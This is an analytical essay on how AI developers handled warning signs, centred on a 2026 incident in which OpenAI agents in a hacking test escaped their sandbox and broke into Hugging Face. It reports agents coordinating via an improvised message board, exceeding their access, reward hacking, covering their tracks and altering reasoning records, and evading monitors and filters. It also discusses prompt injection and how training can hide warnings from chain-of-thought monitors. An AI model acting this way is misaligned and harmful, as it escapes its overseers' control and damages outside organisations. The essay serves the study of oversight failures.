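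The models were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software through a particular weakness. They ran as agents, meaning that they could use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the most the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

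Almost everything the public knows about who knew what comes from OpenAI itself. The company published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, 2026.

### From the first sighting to the restart

The trouble began in training on May 12, when an agent could not find a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. It left the note in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet without permission.

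Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access, but training continued. OpenAI does not name the team in its report, or say how the team interpreted the behavior and whom it told.

On June 27 a security tool detected unusual scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI later discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package service the day before.

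OpenAI has not explained this advice. The test itself may have made the alert look harmless, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack software. Anywhere else in the company, the same scanning would have looked like an intrusion. But the staff had enough information to tell that these agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems instead of their assigned targets.

Late on July 4, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the package service. After another alert the next day, staff found an unauthorized administrator account and concluded that the service had been compromised at the highest level. They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they blocked the known weakness, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog. Testing resumed on July 7.

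The staff had treated the problem as a security flaw and repaired it quickly. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. On-call staff had found the message board eight days earlier, and the unnamed team had seen it in May. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart and soon set up a new message board.

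### How OpenAI learned of the break-in

Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. OpenAI did not notice. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, but did not run them on these tests.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

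On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of the company's own research systems, and the staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. As Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realized it was responsible for the attack when it learned Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. It announced this on July 21.

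Anyone who knew about both the staff's July 5 findings and Hugging Face's announcement had reason to wonder whether OpenAI's agents were involved. OpenAI gives no sign that anyone made the connection before July 20. It was harder to see at the time because criminals also use AI agents, but checking would have taken little effort.

### What training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI searched its old training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no function for this. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and was rewarded again.

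Probing of this kind increased during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The more serious kind of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply, but simply counting incidents would have missed this because the overall rate stayed about the same.

Unlike a burned O-ring on the space shuttle, an uncorrected incident in training can make the next one more likely, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model behind most of the attack had trained while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the model's behavior in July, and it did not report an experiment that retrained the model without them. Still, the possibility was a good reason to investigate in May, even though the behavior had not yet done any harm.

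OpenAI also points out that it often wants agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize. The decision is difficult when an agent finds a clever solution to a programming task, but much less so when it takes control of a computer to change a timestamp.

### Reports of earlier warnings from staff

Two employees also emailed warnings to top OpenAI executives months before the attack, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that no additional security measures followed, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months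 before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the issues people report.

If the article is accurate, the employees identified a real weakness, since OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack. The executives' reply also suggests that schedule pressure affected the decision, as it did for the bankers and shuttle managers. But the emails, as reported, were about monitoring in general, not what the internal team saw in May. Large companies receive many warnings, and reporters are most likely to hear about the ones that came true.

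Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who say staff raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The warnings were about outsiders stealing the company's technology, so they are evidence about its priorities but not about whether it understood the danger from its own agents.

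### What the outside assessors examined

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the attack. They spent six days at the company and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

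The assessors did not judge how well OpenAI detected the problem or responded to it. Their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes among the subjects they did not assess. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the May sighting, and nearly all the records the assessors reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

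According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the assessors that these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. They said this after the attack, so it does not show that they knew about the behavior in May.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the assessors' report, but the assessors say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text. None of this gives much reason to doubt their findings about the agents, but those findings cannot confirm OpenAI's account of its own decisions.

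Other outsiders were more willing to judge the company. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the cybersecurity firm IANS describes the case as a failure of incident response and points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits on the outside investigation "terrifying." Both were responding to the published reports, so they interpret the events but add no independent evidence of what staff knew.

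### Normalization, secrecy or surprise

The restart on July 7 looks most like normalization of deviance. OpenAI staff found a fault, explained it, repaired it and carried on. They still trusted the sandbox to hold agents that had controlled an internal service for more than a week. NASA did something similar after flight 51-B, when it changed the leak check but kept trusting its erosion calculation.

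But normalization of deviance also requires people to lower their standard of what is acceptable, and there is little evidence of that here. OpenAI repaired the flaw instead of declaring it tolerable, and the whole history lasted only weeks. The June 27 advice was the closest thing to official acceptance of the behavior, and it could have become a precedent for the restart. But if the leaders did not know about the message board, they could not have grown used to it.

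Structural secrecy is the explanation with the most direct evidence. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff found it in June, and the leaders responsible in July did not know it existed. This explains why nobody connected the three incidents. It does not explain the advice on June 27, because the staff who gave it knew about both the message board and the scanning. It also does not fully explain the restart. Even without knowing about the message board, the leaders had evidence that someone or something had taken over an internal service, and staff had revoked the agents' credentials, which suggests they suspected the agents. Structural secrecy is also a convenient explanation for a company to give, because it implies that no one's decision caused the failure.

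Staff may not have recognized the behavior as a warning because it was too unfamiliar. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and says that such behavior did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Security staff would naturally look for a flaw to repair, while researchers who study models' behavior might have asked why the agents were cooperating at all. The airlines that Madsen and colleagues studied had similar trouble with near misses that fit no recognized category. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that she had not expected the attack.

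Unfamiliarity with the behavior excuses OpenAI's decisions in May better than its decisions in July. OpenAI had spent about a decade studying models that cheat on their tasks, and it already monitored other work for signs of misbehavior. Cooperation between agents was new, but by July 5 staff had seen its effects on a real system. By then, their lack of understanding was a reason to keep the tests stopped.

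The most plausible account combines all three explanations. Unfamiliarity probably mattered most in May, and structural secrecy kept the May and June findings from the people in charge in July. The restart resembles NASA's habit of making narrow repairs, even if OpenAI's standards had not shifted in the way Vaughan describes. Schedule pressure could have contributed at every stage. OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), so it is hard to be more definite. Messages from June 27 and from the days before the restart would show whether staff considered the danger and dismissed it or never thought of it.

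OpenAI says in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should have." The appeal to hindsight is reasonable for May, when the team may have seen many other oddities that led to nothing. It is weaker for June 27 and weakest for July 7, because nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to see that agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

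The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than OpenAI, which did not say that an earlier response would have prevented the attack. But if OpenAI had kept ExploitGym stopped after July 5, this attack would not have happened, because it came from runs that started on or after July 7. A similar attack might still have happened later if OpenAI had restarted the tests without understanding the agents' behavior.

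### What OpenAI changed by August 26

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on July 20. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It also paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold when OpenAI published its report.

The company then isolated its sandboxes more tightly and further restricted internet access. It began training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. These changes address the behavior itself, which the July 5 repair did not. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

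OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models use tools in this kind of training or in tests, if they are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the attack, so they should do well on this case. An alert alone would not have been enough either. Staff received one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue.

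A new rule about stopping may therefore matter more than the monitors. After the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the opposite of how Lund described the night before the Challenger launch. The June 27 alert was genuine, so the rule would have required staff to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe. In August the company was still deciding which behaviors belonged in which class.

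The rule does not specify when a test may restart, which was the crucial decision in July. OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can approve a restart but did not say what evidence that person would need. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

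## Small failures that AI developers have tolerated

OpenAI's warning signs in 2026 came within about seven weeks, too short a time to show whether its standards were falling. Failures that recur over months or years are more revealing because they make it possible to compare a company's original rules with what it later accepted.

### Uber's self-driving cars before March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was that the operator was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It also blamed Uber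 for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly.

The investigators counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, none of which looks much like a warning that a car would run someone over. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two, a passerby vandalized it. In the other two, one car hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and another hit a parked car after the operator took over to avoid oncoming traffic.

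Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving unit and six other executives and lawyers to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Fortune (2018) quotes his complaints that a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles." The February rate would mean roughly a dozen cases in one month, compared with 37 in 18 months on the investigators' list. Miller blamed operators as well as the technology, so he may have included accidents while a person was driving.

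Neither count is a good measure of the danger to pedestrians, which depended heavily on the operators. Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber relied on operators to stay alert and intervene when the software did not.

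Uber had evidence that operators were not always alert. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the camera footage. Uber's rules required it to fire anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it fired nine of the 18 and gave the other nine more training.

Meanwhile, in the autumn of 2017, Uber stopped putting a second person in the passenger seat to log anything unusual. It gave that job to the driver because a new tablet made logging easier and because, with one person per car, it could run more of them. The change also removed a safeguard, since the second person might have spotted a pedestrian or noticed the driver watching television.

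Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The interference was a real problem, but Uber's software could not do everything the Volvo system could. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber solved the interference by changing its radars' frequency.

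Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but some of those trips took place when each car had two people in it, so they were weaker evidence of how safe one operator would be.

The evidence of discounting is strongest for the months before Miller's email. Packt Hub reports that when he raised a near-crash in November 2017, he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time," as if their frequency were a reason not to worry. According to Gizmodo, Miller also described an incident that Uber had "essentially ignored" and said he thought Waymo, a rival, would have grounded its fleet in response. Miller is one critic, but the NTSB's findings also include the retrained operators and the empty passenger seats.

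It is less fair to blame executives for not reorganizing the unit in five days, but they could have put a second person back in each car fairly quickly. Smart Cities Dive reports that Miller's recommendations included this and a much smaller fleet. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's braking system on and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

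### Hidden instructions that AI agents may obey

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI model will read, such as a web page or an email. A model asked to summarize an inbox might find an email with instructions to forward everything to a stranger, and it might follow them because models cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from other text. The usual rule in computer security is not to let untrusted input trigger important actions.

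In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalizing exceptions to this rule. He said that most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies become less careful or drop human checks because "it worked last time." In his view, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

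According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge weaknesses such as prompt injection, data theft and unintended code execution. Rehberger thinks competition leads them to release the products anyway.

Such openness might mean the companies have weighed the risk and accepted it. That is reasonable for an agent that reads public web pages and summarizes them, since an attacker would gain little, but harder to defend for an agent that can delete a database.

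Rehberger's argument is strongest on how little a clean record proves. The risk is again λ × q, where λ is now the chance that a document contains an attack and q is the chance that the attack succeeds. An agent with a clean record may never have encountered an attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that one document in 100,000 contains an attack and half of attacks succeed. The agent then has a 95% chance of reading 10,000 documents without doing harm. If attackers begin planting instructions in one document in 100, the same agent will do harm about once in every 200 documents. Attackers have more reason to do this as agents gain access to more money and data, so the good record could end just when an attack would do the most damage.

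Willison asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while there are no headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. The experiments on near misses suggest he is right to worry, because people who see no damage tend to feel safe. But he and Rehberger use Vaughan's term loosely. Showing normalization in her sense would require tracing one company's decisions from one exception to the next, and the passages Willison quotes describe a trend across the industry. They make it plausible that AI companies discount warning incidents, but they don't establish that any particular company does.

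### The overly agreeable model of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, overly agreeable. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One likely reason was a new reward in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

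Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published rules for its models discouraged the behavior, but none of the tests required before release measured it. The company released the update and later called this "the wrong call."

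OpenAI's testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who could say only that a cold launch was "away from goodness." They had an informed impression to set against the other side's numbers. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust those numbers over the testers.

The numbers were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The ratings used in training and the A/B test both measured what users liked, and people often like flattery. The test was therefore poorly suited to catching a fault that the ratings had helped cause, just as a second O-ring is a poor backup when the same cold stiffens both.

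The testers' doubts deserved less weight if they often had doubts about updates that turned out well, but OpenAI does not report how often they did. Releasing an update despite a vague warning is also more reasonable because updates are easy to withdraw. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days after the rollout and began restoring the old version the next day. But these steps could not undo the effect on people who had already acted on the model's encouragement. OpenAI admitted that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

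OpenAI discounted a warning here but did not lower a standard, because its process did not treat this kind of fault as a reason to stop a launch. Afterwards it set such a standard, promising to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

### Safety thresholds that moved

A written safety policy can protect a company from a shifting baseline, because the company sets the limits before it knows how inconvenient they will be. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published such a policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required, and it committed the company to pause if its models reached a level before those safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

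Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to provide some future safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

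The main argument, made in the new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

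The table lists some of the changes to the policy. Anthropic (2026) records them in its public log, except for the details of the February 2026 revision.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests of models due every six months instead of every three | Avoids rushed tests; the latest had been three days late |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insiders | "Minor revision" |
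| February 2026 | No commitment to pause; higher threshold for AI that does AI research | Competition and ambiguous thresholds |
| May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Tracks the threat better |

Some of these changes look like a moving baseline. In October 2024 Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the interval between tests, though wanting better tests was a fair reason. Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first put the security standard into effect.

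The most striking example is the old policy's threshold for AI research, which was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult." Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one year. If a model had reached the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but the new policy does not commit it to making that case.

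Even so, Anthropic's reasoning differs from that of NASA's engineers, who believed that the damage was safe. Anthropic argued that the dangers would not shrink if it alone held back, much as Tan does in his model of a race, and not that they had turned out to be smaller. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards, which is the opposite of asking engineers to prove that a joint will fail.

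The February revision therefore looks more like an open decision to accept a risk than like discounting. Whether it was a good decision depends on the claim about competitors, which the company had an obvious commercial interest in believing. The company concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen."

Most of the critics object to the broken promise more than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break the old rules, but argues that people had relied on those rules. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic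 of AI companies, never believed in the old policy. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how governments and competitors would behave, and that the new commitments make it more transparent in ways outsiders can check.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first viewed the new policy negatively but became more positive. They point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and that the old policy, which started from strict future safeguards, let the company relax them if competitors took fewer precautions. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new risk reports.

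Their most useful point is that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict rule can encourage a company to discount warnings if the company must pay for the response and also decides whether there has been a warning. The new policy weakens that incentive, but Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and grades its own progress. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal for testing its safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

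The changelog of the July 2026 version lists four revisions since February. One of them states that Anthropic remains free to pause. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company delayed its next model by six weeks in November. However, outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a promise to pause.

OpenAI faced the same conflict of interest after its models broke into Hugging Face. In its safety policy, the company had promised to "halt further development" of any model whose hacking ability reached a level called Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model would reach that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Nolan (2026) quotes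 several experts who thought the models had reached the Critical level. Asked whether they had, OpenAI did not answer directly but said it was carrying out a review.

The first test mentions flaws "of all severity levels," and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. He still thought a plain reading favored Critical. OpenAI stopped training and using the main model by July 25, which was at least part of the promised step, but it did not say whether its criterion applied.

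OpenAI had relied on a narrow reading before. In February 2026, critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at High, should have had safeguards against deceptive behavior during internal use. OpenAI replied that its policy required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. By July, its models were working on their own for days. Both disputes were about whether a model met the definition, and OpenAI made that decision itself. Even if OpenAI did not lower its threshold, the disputes show that a threshold can become much less effective without a change in wording.

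Companies also apply different standards in public and in private. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan of the research group GovAI that developers often run their strongest models internally without key safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged doing so in tests during which their models attacked other companies. It is reasonable to turn off safeguards that make a model refuse when testing its abilities, but that doesn't justify turning off monitoring, since developers can monitor a model without limiting it.

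### Warnings that training can hide

A developer's response to a warning sign in an AI model's behavior can affect whether the next one is visible at all, whereas NASA's decisions about burned O-rings did not make later burns harder to see.

A developer that finds a model discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning may penalize the model in training. If the penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can avoid it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

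Incident counts can fall because a model mentions fewer of its shortcuts, even if it takes just as many. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a week and mentions 90 in its reasoning. If training leads it to mention only 60, a monitor that reads its reasoning will find a third fewer, although the model still takes 100. This can happen without the people in charge lowering any standard or ignoring anything. They would respond to a warning and then see fewer warnings, which would normally suggest that their response had worked.

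Such a response could produce the conditions for disaster myopia, because it creates a quiet period even though the risk has not fallen. Developers can remove the most direct cause by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, but they could still get a similar result if they discard each version that sets off a monitor and keep the first that does not.

Agents themselves may also try to hide evidence. According to Gioino, Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning.

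### Bad habits that agents may share

AI agents may also pick up bad practices from one another, much as NASA's engineers inherited one another's standards. At OpenAI, agents found the notes that others had left in the package service and added their own. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Imitation may not explain all of this, because agents running on the same model are likely to find the same tricks independently.

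An incident involving one agent in a group is also a warning about the others, and a developer who corrects only the agent it caught will probably miss others that need correcting.

This matters most where agents do the developers' own work, such as writing code, running tests and checking the results. Human engineers who review each other's work may also share bad habits, as happened at Thiokol and NASA, but those habits took years to spread and some engineers still objected. Agents could pick up a shared habit within a single project. If the agents that check the work use the same cheat as the agents that did it, hundreds of approvals may be little better evidence than one that the work is sound.

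## When AI incidents did change what developers do

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training and canceled a model, and its competitors searched their own records for similar behavior. Earlier incidents, at least one of them more harmful, had led to much less change. This difference is hard to explain if organizations simply discount every warning until a disaster happens.

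### Attacks that drew little response

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called GTG-1002, had used the company's programming tool Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The news made front pages, but according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), a newsletter essay, the biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

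Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about domestic violence victims, and took control of the infrastructure behind the state of Jalisco's computer systems. The essay calls this case "wildly under-reported." In May, the security firm Dragos reported that Claude had also done most of the technical work in a breach of a large water utility. The attackers had not planned to target the equipment that runs the physical plant, but Claude identified it without prompting and worked out a route to it.

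In April 2026 Anthropic reported, deep inside a 244-page document, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without being told to. OpenAI's agents did something similar three months later. On July 1 the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it considered the first ransomware attacker to run on AI from start to finish, but few people outside the security industry noticed.

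*Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld Mythos in April because of its hacking ability. In June the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models after someone claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Both steps were more disruptive than a hearing, but both were taken in response to the model's abilities rather than its escape. Companies may also have made changes they never announced.

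### What companies found when they looked

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found three cases in which its models had hacked outside organizations. Meta disclosed a case on August 6. Google announced on September 18 that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). The public therefore didn't learn of the Google incident until two months after that attack.

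On September 9, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, summarized in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026). A testing partner had mistakenly connected the test environments to the internet, and the models had instructions telling them they were in a simulation. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not hidden what they were doing. It asked METR to investigate independently.

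The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. It said no harm resulted.

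The institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often acknowledged in separate questioning that such an attack would be harmful. In October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty," a much harsher verdict than it had given on the September cases. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but remarked more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real work.

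Politicians also responded quickly. On August 3 the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its data on the attack. By late September the Senate was considering an "AI Kill Switch Act," which would require developers to build systems that people can slow, pause or turn off. Letters and draft bills take little effort, so they are weak evidence of lasting change.

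The search for past incidents grew much larger in September. Parekh, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites or tried to evade monitors. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public hosting sites. They had also sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations trade data site between April and June, getting around a filter meant to block them. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

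The number of episodes is weak evidence about whether agents were getting worse, because it includes tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behavior, and companies had only just begun to look. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe found so far. If so, the review should raise estimates of how often agents misbehave and lower estimates of how often a misbehaving agent does serious damage. The overall risk could be higher or lower than developers had thought.

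### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it restarted them case by case.

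OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and because of early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. Astra was unreleased and had no part in the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." But the pause began in late July, before OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. The dates suggest that the attack mattered more than this statement implies, though OpenAI may have had some evidence about Astra earlier.

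OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. A company that only wanted to reassure the public could have chosen a measure that used less.

The pause did not stop new releases for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It had also dissolved its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work across groups could weaken it or bring it closer to the people who train the models.

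On September 20 another agent got out of its sandbox. A configuration error let it reach the internet through a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the addresses of websites. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when the company took a week to discover the break-in. But staff stopped the training only after two and a half hours. If this alert was among the most severe, staff missed OpenAI's new 30-minute limit by about two hours.

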